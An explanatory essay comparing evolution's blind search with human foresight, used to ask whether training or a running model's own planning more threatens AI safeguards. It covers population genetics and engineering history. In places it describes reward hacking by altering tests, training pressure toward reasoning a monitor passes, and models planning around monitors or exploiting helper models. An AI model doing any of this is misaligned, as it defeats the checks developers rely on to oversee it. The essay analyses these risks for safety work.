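# Evolution and human design as evidence on whether blind search or foresight is the greater threat to AI safeguards

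## The argument from evolution and the terms it uses

Natural selection and human engineering have both produced complicated machinery that works. Selection had billions of years but no plan, while engineers have had only a few centuries but can think ahead. People who study AI safety compare the two because something like each of them shapes an AI model's behaviour. Training is a long automatic search that sets the model's internal numbers, and the finished model can then make plans of its own while it works. Developers build safeguards against the results of both search and planning, and want to know which is more likely to get past them. Some people take the history of life as evidence that planning is, while others take much the same history as evidence that search is.

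### Natural selection and optimisation

Natural selection is the process in which genes that leave more copies of themselves become more common over generations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, explains it in *An Alien God* (2007) with the rattlesnake's tail. Snakes with slightly better rattles survived more often, perhaps because other animals were wary of the noise, so the genes for better rattles spread without anyone planning it. Mutations are random, but which ones survive is not, so even a small correlation between a gene and the number of offspring has a large effect over a few million years.

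Complicated organs arise piece by piece, not by chance assembly of all their parts at once. Yudkowsky describes the pattern in *The Wonder of Evolution* (2007). A gene A spreads because it is a little useful on its own. Once A is everywhere, a gene B that is useful only alongside A can spread too. Then comes a modified A that depends on B. After enough rounds, removing any single part breaks the machinery, even though every step was an improvement.

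Yudkowsky's general term, covering selection and engineering alike, is an optimisation process: one that hits a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. His example in *Optimization* (2008) is a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange the car's atoms, almost none is a vehicle of any kind, so a Corolla is good evidence that some process was steering towards vehicles. He also proposed a measure of the steering, and set it out at more length in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank every possible outcome from worst to best. If there are N outcomes, and n of them are at least as good as the actual one, then

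optimisation power = log₂(N / n) bits.

A four-digit padlock has 10,000 possible codes and only one opens it, so finding that code takes about 13 bits of optimization. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20. For natural selection, "better" just means leaving more copies. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody can calculate the number of bits exactly outside small, formal problems, so the measure is useful more as a definition than as a practical tool.

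This measure of optimisation power leaves out effort. A thief who tries all 10,000 codes and a thief who finds the code on a note in the owner's desk both achieve 13 bits. One reader of *Optimization* objected in the comments that, if the number of evaluations does not count, the "best" method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky's essay had already proposed dividing the power by the resources spent, and he defines intelligence as efficient optimisation. He calls evolution stupid in that sense, while granting that human engineers cannot yet build a butterfly.

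### Blind search and foresight

A blind search tries variants and keeps the better ones, without a model of what a change will lead to. A baker who randomly changes one quantity in a recipe each morning, and keeps the change if more loaves sell, is running a blind search. Foresight means choosing a change because a model of the world predicts its effects before anyone tries it. The baker uses foresight when leaving out the salt because the new butter is already salted. Search volume is the number of variants that a process tries against a given target. The number means little without its unit, which may be recipes, organisms, generations or attempts at a task.

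Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* uses the human retina as an example of what a blind search cannot do. The light-sensitive cells sit at the back and the nerves come out at the front, so the nerves have to pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. An engineer would reverse the whole arrangement. But no single mutation can reroute every part at once, and an animal with its cells reversed and its nerves in the old place cannot see. Biologists call this a fitness valley, a series of intermediate variants worse than the present one that a lineage must cross to reach a better one. Selection tends not to carry a lineage across. A designer can change several parts together, or accept a useless intermediate version because it leads to a better one.

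Real cases often mix blind selection with design. In *the selfish machine*, a summary of their paper on selection among AI systems, Boudry and Friederich rank whether selection is blind or guided as the most important difference between biological and AI evolution. They call computer viruses a marginal case of natural selection. The most infectious viruses survive, as in nature, but intelligent designers wrote many of them, and they often do not mutate at all.

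### Training and run time

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Jacob Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that such a network has two separate phases, unlike human learning. The weights change during training and stay fixed at run time, when people use the model.

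The training search is the adjustment of a model's weights, over many steps, to improve its score on the training signal, which is the loss or reward that determines how the weights change. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes from the network itself the direction of change that most reduces the error, then moves every weight a little in that direction. Suppose a model has to guess the next word of a sentence and gives the right word a low probability. For each weight, the training program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the right word more likely, and shifts the weight that way. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. The program then repeats the process with the next batch of text. Gradient descent has no foresight because it calculates only the slope at the weights' present values.

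Reinforcement learning is training in which a model makes whole attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. For example, a model might try to repair a faulty program, with automatic tests as the grader. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers of the score did not intend, such as by altering the tests so that they always pass.

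Run-time foresight is the planning a trained model does while it works on a task, with its weights fixed. For example, before editing a file, a coding model might predict that the edit will break a second file, and so prepare the second file first.

A safeguard is anything meant to keep an AI system's behaviour within what its developers intend. The term covers quite different things:

- a grader, which is supposed to give high scores only to work that the developers would approve of;
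- safety training, which for example makes a model refuse to help with a weapon;
- a monitor, a program or person that watches what a running model does and raises an alarm;
- an access limit, such as a test machine with no internet connection.

### The argument in five premises

1. Evolution amounted to an enormous search, carried on for a very long time.
2. Human designers surpassed much of its work within centuries.
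3. Foresight, and not a greater number of trials, explains how they did it.
4. What wins at building things also wins at getting past defences.
5. Training resembles evolution, and the trained model at run time resembles the human designer.

The conclusion is that a model's own foresight is a greater threat to safeguards than the training search that produced it.

The argument as set out above is a reconstruction. Its first three premises come from Yudkowsky's essays of 2007 and 2008, most directly *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), which contrasts the slowness of selection with a programmer who designs a mechanism of a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky writes that people can design one part in anticipation of another, change several parts together, learn from a single test, and decide which changes are worth trying. His version of the second premise is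 more guarded than the one above. He thinks biology is still ahead in some respects, such as the butterfly's ability to copy itself, but that humans only began to accumulate knowledge in earnest about four hundred years ago and that the balance shifts further toward human design every decade.

Yudkowsky admits a gap in the third premise, since he can list what human designers do but does not claim to know how brains do it. His closest attempt at an explanation is *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue he wrote during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how abruptly AI would advance. In it, two observers who have never met an intelligent creature argue over what the first humans might achieve. The Skeptic asks how a brain could find good designs without running millions of real-world tests. The Believer answers "abstraction", meaning that the merits of a few designs carry information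 about untried ones, so a brain can skip most of the possible designs. When a commenter asked whether the parallel with AI was a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was, and added that if the parallel had proved anything, the debate would have been over.

The fourth premise has the least support. The notion of an optimisation process gives it some, since a way past a safeguard is also a small target in a large space, and whatever is good at hitting such targets should be good at hitting this one. But breaking a safeguard may differ from building something. A working car needs hundreds of parts to fit together, while a defence may fail through one flaw. If the search can reach that flaw in a single small step, without passing through worse attempts first, foresight gives little advantage.

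The fifth premise has more support. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe gradient descent and natural selection as optimisers that both "blindly adjust inner parameters" until the outward behaviour is right. Most of the piece is about how the two differ, though, and they warn against loose biological analogies. Buckman compares training to evolution for a different reason. A person can learn a skill from an explanation or a handful of examples, whereas training a broadly capable model takes the text of the entire internet, which looks to him more like evolving than learning.

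Contraception is the standard example for the analogy between the running model and the human designer. Selection favoured only the spread of genes, but it produced brains that invented condoms, as Yudkowsky observes in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Those brains used foresight to defeat the criterion that shaped them. He also insists in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that selection and intelligent design are "almost absolutely different" processes. If so, it would be a mistake to judge a planning model by how the search that made it behaves. His book with Soares uses the condom example somewhat differently. According to the summary in *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, the book argues that alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed because a process that selects for one thing can produce creatures that care about another. This claim is about what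 training produces, and a reader could accept it and still think that the training search is a greater threat than the running model.

### The opposing argument

The opposing case starts with how blind search has performed against defences, rather than how well it builds things. Bacteria have no foresight, yet they have evolved resistance to drugs that chemists used foresight to develop. If an unplanned process can overcome a planned defence, the millions of years it took to produce an eye are little reassurance about safeguards.

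Second, a blind search needs no intention, so there is none to detect. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of a plot will find nothing if training has merely shifted the weights towards behaviour that the grader scores too highly. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that learning itself is the source of pressure on safeguards, whether or not the learning system is trying to work against anyone. This argument requires only a flaw in the safeguard and a process that keeps whatever scores well, so it doesn't depend on hostility. Others deny that training is an adversary in any useful sense, and a sceptic in the short dialogue that opens *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* asks why there should be a hostile system to worry about in the first place.

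Training makes many attempts against the same grader and keeps something from each success. A single running model on a single task gets far fewer tries, and someone may be watching, though developers narrow the gap by running many copies at once. The tries in training are also against the real grader. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts slow methods that plan badly but work on ground truth with faster ones that can be badly biased. Applied to safeguards, this means that a planner that misunderstands a monitor will make a mistaken plan, an error blind search avoids because it doesn't model the monitor. *evolution is dumb and slow right* grants that evolution is both, but argues that this description misses how much evolution covers. It holds that comparing only the algorithms undercounts the trials, because selection is a physical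 process that isn't confined to the computer.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a search by its efficiency or by whether it succeeds, as in the example of the two thieves and the padlock. When Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid, he means that it achieves little per unit of resources, and foresight easily does better on that measure. But the padlock's owner needs to know whether the lock opens, and a blind search with enough tries is as bad for the owner as a clever one. The first side replies that some targets are beyond any feasible number of tries. Yudkowsky cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do in an hour what evolution could not do in a billion years. So a good deal depends on whether the holes in actual safeguards lie within a few small steps of ordinary behaviour or can be reached only through intermediate steps that only a planner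 would take, because they give worse results at first.

The two threats can also combine. In reinforcement learning, the model making each attempt may itself be able to plan, and if its plan exploits a flaw in the grader, the training search reinforces that behavior.

### What the answer changes for a developer

A developer who thinks the training search is the greater threat will work first on the training signal, by making graders harder to fool and inspecting what the highest-scoring attempts actually did. A developer more worried about run-time foresight will start by limiting the running model, which means tightening access, monitoring it more closely, and reducing the information it can access about how the monitoring works. Most developers will want some of each, but they have limited time and staff, and a measure against one threat can be nearly useless against the other.

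*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, makes the choice more concrete. It considers "helpers", which are AI models that assist in training or checking a main model. According to the paper, the main model is more likely to exploit a helper if the helper supplies the training signal, or if the main model has situational awareness. A model has situational awareness when it knows what it is and what circumstances it is in, for instance that it is being tested. The risk is lower when training pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects the model's inner workings.

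A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can therefore face one threat or both, depending on how the developer uses it. If its verdicts feed into the reward, every training step pushes the weights towards reasoning that the monitor passes, whether or not that reasoning is honest. If the developer uses the verdicts only to block actions at run time, training doesn't create that pressure, but a model that knows about the monitor can still plan around it.

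## How much searching evolution did, and how little each trial gained

Nobody disputes the argument's first premise, that evolution was an enormous search. But published estimates of its size count quite different things, and each trial may have achieved little.

### Organisms, generations and operations

The simplest way to count evolution's trials is to count organisms, since every creature born is a test of its genes. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) give several such counts in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, which asks whether a computer could repeat the evolution of intelligence. About 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) are alive today, along with some 10¹⁹ insects and fewer than 10¹⁰ people. They also cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. The lower figure cannot be right if bacteria count as creatures,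 because more than that are alive now. If 5 × 10³⁰ cells divided once a year for three billion years, the total would be about 10⁴⁰, at the top of Baum's range.

Baum wanted to show that evolution could not have found its genomes by brute force, and simple arithmetic supports this. The human genome is about three billion letters long. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of only 67 has about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible versions, more than all the creatures in his highest estimate.

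Counting generations gives a far smaller number. Animals have had nerve cells for roughly 600 million years, so a lineage that breeds once a year has been through about 6 × 10⁸ rounds of selection. The human lineage has had perhaps 250,000 generations since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. The number of generations matters because a larger population can test more variants at once, but it can't test the second step of a sequence before the first has happened.

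A third unit is the computation needed to simulate evolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used it as one of several guides to how much computation might produce "transformative AI" (TAI). She multiplied the about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by about 10²⁵ operations per second in all the nervous systems alive at a given moment, and got 10⁴¹ operations. The second figure assumes that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, with 10²¹ such animals alive at a time and 10,000 operations per second in each. Cotra says she had not investigated these inputs very thoroughly, and her estimate leaves out whatever came before true neurons.

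Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate, but of speed rather than total operations. They calculated that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of nervous systems within one year. (The inputs they list seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.) A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total would be between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, and Cotra's figure is towards the bottom of that range. Most of the spread comes from how much detail the simulation includes, since simulating a neuron might take anywhere from a few operations per second to ten billion.

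These operations are the computation needed to run each animal's brain for its whole life and so test how well the animal does, which means that trying one variant takes many operations. If Cotra's worms lived for a week each, a life would take about six billion operations, and her 10⁴¹ operations would cover about 10³¹ lives. Treating 10⁴¹ as a count of attempts therefore overstates the number of trials by a factor of billions.

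The estimates may also be too high or too low as a measure of what it took to produce intelligence. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom describe how much of it went elsewhere, for instance into the continuing race between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had already proved lethal also kept recurring. An engineer could avoid some of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the search by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

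The opposite worry is that Earth was lucky. Any intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens. If intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the search that produced humans was vastly larger than the search on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom think the evidence rules out many versions of this possibility, but not all.

### What a single mutation gains

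*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives two formulas from population genetics that show how much selection gains from its trials. They apply to a mutation whose carriers have, on average, 1 + s times as many children as everyone else, so s is 0.03 for a 3% advantage.

The chance that a new mutation of this kind spreads to the whole population is about 2s, which here is 6%. The other 94% of the time it disappears, usually within a few generations, because it starts with a single carrier who may simply be unlucky. Let p be the chance that the line of copies never dies out. If the number of copies passed on varies at random around an average of 1 + s (a Poisson distribution), then

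1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p),

and for small s the solution is close to p = 2s. The size of the population doesn't come into it.

A mutation that does spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone, where N is the population size. In each generation the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s. It has to rise from about 1/N, when there is one carrier, to about N, when there is one non-carrier left. That is a growth of N², which at a rate of s per generation takes ln(N²)/s. For s = 0.03 and N = 100,000:

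2 × ln(100,000) / 0.03 = 2 × 11.51 / 0.03 ≈ 768 generations.

In humans, this takes about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. A population of 500,000 needs only 107 more generations. Yudkowsky added in the comments that these are average cases, and that it would be very surprising if the process were ten times faster or slower.

The wait for the right mutation can be longer than the time it takes to spread. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million letters, a particular change turns up about once in a hundred generations. Each appearance has a 6% chance of taking hold, so it will need about 17 appearances, or 1,700 generations, to do so. By then 1.7 billion individuals have been born. The mutation then needs another 921 generations to spread. Those births tested many other mutations too, but it took over a billion of them to establish this one-letter change,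 which gave a 3% advantage.

Evolution is slower still when one gene depends on another, as with Yudkowsky's genes A and B, where B is useful only alongside A. Suppose B gives a 5% advantage to animals that have A and none to the rest. When only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, that chance is 10%. So B is unlikely to spread until A has, and anything that depends on B is unlikely to spread until B has. Yudkowsky estimates that each step takes about a thousand generations and a complex organ takes several million years.

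### How much information selection can add

Selection works on many genes at the same time, so what happens to one mutation is a poor measure of selection's total effect. If human ancestors had replaced their genes strictly one after another, with each new gene giving a 1% advantage in a population of a million, each replacement would have taken 2,763 generations. There would have been time for about ninety replacements since the split from chimpanzees.

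Several researchers have asked how many bits of information selection can add to the whole genome per generation. Specifying which of the four DNA letters belongs at one position takes two bits. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, found that the rate is proportional to the "substitutional load", the fitness that a population loses while replacing a gene with a better version. He estimated that animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, or a fifth of a bit per year. The total is about 12 megabytes, a sixtieth of what the human genome can hold.

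Yudkowsky reaches a similar rate from family size in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). In a stable population, two children per couple survive to breed on average. If a couple has 16 children, selection can keep 2 of the 16, which is three bits. Mammals have fewer children, and chance kills many of the fitter ones, so he estimates roughly one bit per generation for mammals. That bit is split among all the variants under selection in the whole gene pool.

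Robert Worden had proposed a similar limit in 1995. He argued that the information expressed in one part of an organism, such as its brain, can grow no faster than the selection pressure on that part allows, which is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a personal essay, objects that this limit rises with the logarithm of the selection pressure, and that some organisms are under enormous pressure. This objection is weak because logarithms grow slowly. A fish that lays a million eggs, of which two survive, gains at most 19 bits by Yudkowsky's method, and only if luck plays no part in which two survive. The essay also criticizes Worden for ignoring cultural inheritance and genetic engineering. That is fair if evolution is defined broadly, but those processes involve people who think ahead, so they don't show that blind selection is any faster.

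The physicist David MacKay came to a very different answer in 1999. He agreed that a population gains at most about one bit per generation when mutation is the only source of variety, but found that with sexual reproduction it could gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome in bits. Suppose a genome has 10,000 places, each either right or wrong, and half of each animal's places are right. Mixing the parents' genes produces children who average 5,000 right places, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half of the children breed, the average rises by about 40 places in one generation. The next round of mixing then spreads the children out again. Sex can also put two good mutations from different animals into the same grandchild, while without sex those mutations would compete.

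MacKay's result depends on what Shulman and Bostrom call a simple additive model of fitness, in which every place in the genome contributes a fixed amount, whatever the other places contain. This rules out the case of genes A and B, where one part is worthless without the other. Some traits, such as height, are close to additive, and selection can probably change them quickly. The lower figures are a better guide for new machinery with interdependent parts.

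A more general treatment explains most of the remaining disagreement. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved that

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. C measures how much fitness varies within the population. If half the organisms breed equally well and the other half don't breed at all, C is one bit. A thousand asexual organisms could then gain up to a thousand bits in a generation, far more than Kimura or Worden allowed. In their calculations, selection was strong enough to make the outcome certain. Selection that strong is inefficient because it mostly affects how quickly a gene spreads, rather than whether it spreads in the end. Selection that only slightly changes a gene's odds of spreading can gain up to N times as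 much for the same variation in fitness.

Hledík and colleagues also simulated weak selection on many genes at once. Their population had just 40 organisms, with 1,000 genes each. Every gene had a good and a bad version, and each good version added 1% to fitness. Each gene held less than a tenth of a bit, because chance often replaced the good version with the bad one, but together the genes held 88 bits. So the objection that selection works in parallel is correct, and the older limits were too strict as general laws.

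But the new limit grows only in proportion to the number of organisms, N, so each organism contributes at most k × C bits by living or dying. When half the population breeds, that is one or two bits, and real populations may fall far short of this maximum.

### A rare step in the laboratory

These formulas describe idealised populations. The biologist Richard Lenski has been studying real ones since 1988, when he started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each flask contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which they normally cannot use when oxygen is present. The bacteria go through six or seven generations a day, so 768 generations take less than four months.

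A mutant that could live on citrate would have a large supply of food to itself. Yet for more than 30,000 generations none of the twelve populations produced a successful one, although billions of mutations occurred in each. One population had done so by generation 31,500. Blount, Borland and Lenski described the case in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008). They wanted to know whether the delay was due to the need for one extremely rare mutation, or for an ordinary one that worked only after earlier changes. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so they could restart evolution from different points in the population's history.

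They found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the original strain, and none among 9 × 10¹² cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often. Some mutation before generation 20,000 had evidently prepared the way for citrate use, much as A does for B, but selection can't have favoured it for that reason, because citrate use was still more than 10,000 generations away.

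Another laboratory got the same ability far more quickly. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich reported in 2016 that they isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants of *E. coli*, with the first key mutations appearing in as few as 12 generations. They grew the bacteria with citrate as almost the only food. Lenski's flasks received fresh glucose every day, so a mutant that was only slightly able to use citrate had little time to benefit. Much of the difference between 12 generations and 31,500 therefore comes from how strongly each experiment favored mutants with a slight ability to use citrate, and the longer wait is not a fixed measure of how hard the step is.

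### Volume relative to a target

Bacteria are the best case for search by volume, because they are numerous enough for several particular changes to occur in one cell at once. *E. coli* makes roughly one error per ten billion letters copied, so two particular errors will occur together in about one cell in 10²⁰, and three in about one cell in 10³⁰. With 5 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes alive, even a particular triple change could happen somewhere on Earth in every generation. A fourth simultaneous change would need about 10⁴⁰ cells, or roughly all that have ever lived. In practice the search finds fewer useful combinations than this, because those cells belong to many species and a given change matters only in some of them, though it can find more where the intermediate variants do no harm and can survive for a while. Each extra letter that has to change at the same moment multiplies the number of cells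 needed by ten billion, so a search of almost any size can fail to cross a fitness valley only a few letters wide.

Bacteria can also gain thousands of letters of DNA in one step by taking in a whole gene from another species. This lets useful genes move between bacterial lineages, whereas Yudkowsky is right that a new snake venom is no help to foxes. But the gene must first have evolved in another lineage by small improvements, so the exchange spreads solutions much faster than it creates them.

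All this makes evolution's total number of trials hard to use as evidence of what blind search can do. Evolution had no single target, and most of its roughly 10⁴⁰ organisms were irrelevant to any particular one. More bacteria in the soil, for example, would not have made the ancestors of fish any more likely to evolve eyes. The trials that count towards a target are those in which success was both possible and rewarded. For citrate use in Lenski's experiment, these were mainly the cells in one flask that already carried the preparatory mutation. For attempts against an AI safeguard, the relevant count is likewise the number that started close enough to a flaw to find it.

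## What human designers did that evolution did not

According to the second and third premises, human designers surpassed much of evolution's work within centuries, and did so by foresight. The history of machines supports part of each claim, but designers also used a lot of trial and error, and living things still do some jobs better than any machine.

### Five things that foresight permits

*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* lists things that designers can do and natural selection can't, but does not work through a real machine. The first nuclear reactor illustrates two of them. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team in Chicago built it by stacking uranium and graphite bricks. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and these can split other atoms. If k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and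 grows when k is above 1. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recounts how Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks.

The team therefore had rods ready to hold the reaction back, covered in cadmium because it absorbs neutrons. They had designed the rods for a part of the pile that did not exist yet, since the rods have nothing to control in a pile of 40 layers. A process that kept whichever pile gave the strongest reaction would have discarded the rods, because they only weaken the reaction.

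Fermi could also reject a design on paper. When the team pulled a rod out, k rose to 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late; without them, k was 0.9946. A pile that reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons would have doubled its neutrons every tenth of a second. Fermi could rule that pile out by arithmetic, whereas someone who kept adding bricks to see what happened would have discovered the problem by building it.

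Railways show why it helps to change several parts together. Britain's Great Western Railway originally set its rails about 2.1 metres apart, while most other British lines used 1.4 metres. Trains built for one width can't run on the other, so changing only the track or only the trains would have stopped the service. Over one weekend in May 1892, more than 4,000 workers moved the rails on over 170 miles of line, and trains of the new width were running on the Monday. The company could cross this fitness valley because its managers knew the new arrangement would work.

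Designers can also learn from one failure and apply the lesson to other designs, whereas a harmful mutation that kills one animal leaves the rest of its species as it was. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate gale in November 1940, four months after it opened. Engineers studied models of it in a wind tunnel and gave its replacement a much deeper and stiffer deck. They then stiffened other suspension bridges that had not failed.

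Finally, designers can copy just the principle of something unrelated. Herman Hollerith, who built the punched-card machines that counted the 1890 United States census, recalled getting the idea from a railway conductor who punched a description of each passenger, such as hair colour, into the ticket. Hollerith built quite different hardware around that principle. Bacteria can take in a gene from another species, but it has to work in its new cell more or less as it is.

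### Artefacts and organisms on the same measures

There is no thorough comparison of designed and evolved solutions. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 problems on which the two could be compared, such as hovering and adhesion, but gives no results. The table below uses individual well-known cases and approximate figures.

| Measure | Evolved | Designed |
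|---|---|---|
| Speed in level flight | common swift, 112 km/h | SR-71 aircraft, 3,500 km/h |
| Range without refuelling | bar-tailed godwit, 13,500 km | Voyager aircraft, 40,000 km |
| Sunlight converted to usable energy | most crops, about 1% | commercial solar panels, over 20% |
| Signal speed | fast nerve fibre, 120 m/s | optical fibre, 200,000,000 m/s |
| Tensile strength | limpet tooth, up to 6.5 gigapascals | carbon fibre, 7 gigapascals |
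| Energy absorbed before breaking | Darwin's bark spider silk, 350 MJ/m³ | Kevlar, 50 MJ/m³ |
| Self-repair | broken bone, a few months | self-healing concrete, cracks under 1 mm |
| Self-replication | *E. coli*, 20 minutes in good conditions | no machine, from raw materials |
| Computation per joule | human brain, perhaps 5 × 10¹³ operations | Nvidia B200 chip (2024), about 2 × 10¹² |

Human designers outperform evolution by the largest margins where a single quantity matters and fuel is plentiful. The SR-71 was about thirty times as fast as a swift, but it carried more than 30 tonnes of fuel and needed a runway, a ground crew and a factory, while a swift catches its food in flight and reproduces. Self-healing concrete hardly counts as a win for design, since one common kind contains living bacteria that fill the cracks with limestone.

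The last row is the least certain. *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's 2020 report, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, so the chip could be anywhere from four times more energy-efficient than the brain to 2,500 times less. According to *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, the gap more or less closes if the energy used to produce a person's food counts too. That is a fair way to compare energy use in operation, but then the energy needed to make the chip should also count, and biology is far more efficient at manufacturing.

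Living things also store data more densely than human devices do. According to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card measures 0.6 millimetres per side and holds 17.6 trillion bits. If it is a cube, that is about 8 × 10¹³ bits per cubic millimetre. The nucleus of a human cell is about 0.006 millimetres across and contains about 12 billion bits of DNA, so it stores data over a thousand times more densely.

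Cotra's report took its general figure for how human designs compare with evolved ones from a rough table by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped with the report. He compared the energy or mass that each needs for the same performance, and found that human artefacts were typically 100 to 1,000 times worse. They also cost another 100 to 10,000 times more to make. He put artificial hearts at 10 to 100 times worse than real ones, and cameras at 1,000 to 10,000 times worse than the eye. Solar panels were an exception, since they convert sunlight better than plants do.

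Some of these estimates are fragile. Christiano estimated that a dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over the week, and guessed from the kidneys' share of body weight that they use half a watt. But kidneys use an unusual amount of energy for their weight, and physiologists put the figure nearer 7 watts. The machine then uses about 25 times as much power as the kidneys, rather than over 300 times.

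He also converted prices into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour. By this method, a solar panel takes 4,000 days to produce as much energy as was used to make it, while the fastest-growing water plants take half a day. Studies that add up the energy actually used to make a panel usually find that it takes about a year, which would make the plants around 700 times faster instead of 8,000.

Cotra's report settled on a milder penalty, assuming that an AI model will need ten times as much computation as a brain to do the same work. Yudkowsky objected that research and natural selection find designs in such different ways that neither is a guide to the other. Telescopes and eyes both focus light through lenses, but they differ so much in scale that a single efficiency ratio means little. This is a good objection to using Christiano's table to forecast AI. The report's forecast of human-level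 AI around the 2050s has also held up poorly, and a review on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) calls it no longer plausible. But the date also depended on many other assumptions, so its failure is little evidence about hearts and cameras.

Christiano's table and the list of rockets, transistors and power stations in Yudkowsky's essay are compatible. Yudkowsky chose things that evolution never made, while Christiano chose jobs that animals or plants already do, so evolution had a head start. The second premise is true of maximum performance on many measures, but generally false of efficiency, repair and manufacture.

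### Trial and error in human invention

The psychologist Donald Campbell would have rejected the third premise. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), he argued that every real increase in knowledge depends on blind trials at some level. A ship without radar may find a rock by hitting it. Radar sends pulses in all directions, wherever the rocks are, and detects them from the echoes. The pulses are still blind trials, but they pose almost no risk to the ship. Campbell thought the mind does something similar when it tries out ideas and keeps the ones that fit.

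Campbell defined "blind" strictly, so that a trial is not blind if it uses the direction of an earlier trial's error to correct it. Fermi's method seems not to qualify, since he calculated where to position the rods and adjusted them as the readings came in. Campbell answered that such shortcuts contain knowledge that people, or their ancestors, first gained through blind trials.

Chess shows how much the shortcuts matter. Yudkowsky credits the world champion Garry Kasparov with examining about two moves per second. IBM's computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second when it narrowly beat him in 1997. If Kasparov had been trying moves blindly, he would have had no chance. Campbell could reply that Kasparov's sense of a promising move came from years of practice. It surely did, but he practiced on other positions, and what he learned helped him in ones he had never seen.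 Campbell's theory explains where such knowledge may come from, but a person using it is not searching blindly.

Research on cumulative culture raises a more difficult problem for the third premise, because it describes useful technology that nobody involved understood. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste but leaves cyanide that can poison people over several years. A cook who skipped the extra steps would notice nothing wrong for a long time, so probably nobody worked out the whole procedure by reasoning.

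*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which students adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each student had five tries and then passed on the latest results to the next student in a chain of five. The wheels became faster along the chain, but the later students understood the physics no better than the first ones did. However, the task made improvement without understanding easy, because the wheel had only a few weights to move, every setting gave a wheel of some sort, and the students could measure the effect of each change immediately.

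Culture may also explain much of the speed of human progress. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that animals pass on only their genes, so what they learn dies with them. Humans also pass on what they have learned. Fermi, for example, relied on other people's discovery of the neutron and some of their measurements of uranium. So the third premise has to allow for inherited knowledge as well as individual planning, but it is still not a claim about the number of trials. Yudkowsky's impression is that an extra decade helps science much more than extra scientists do, as one would expect if discoveries have to build on one another. He concedes that he knows most fields only from a distance.

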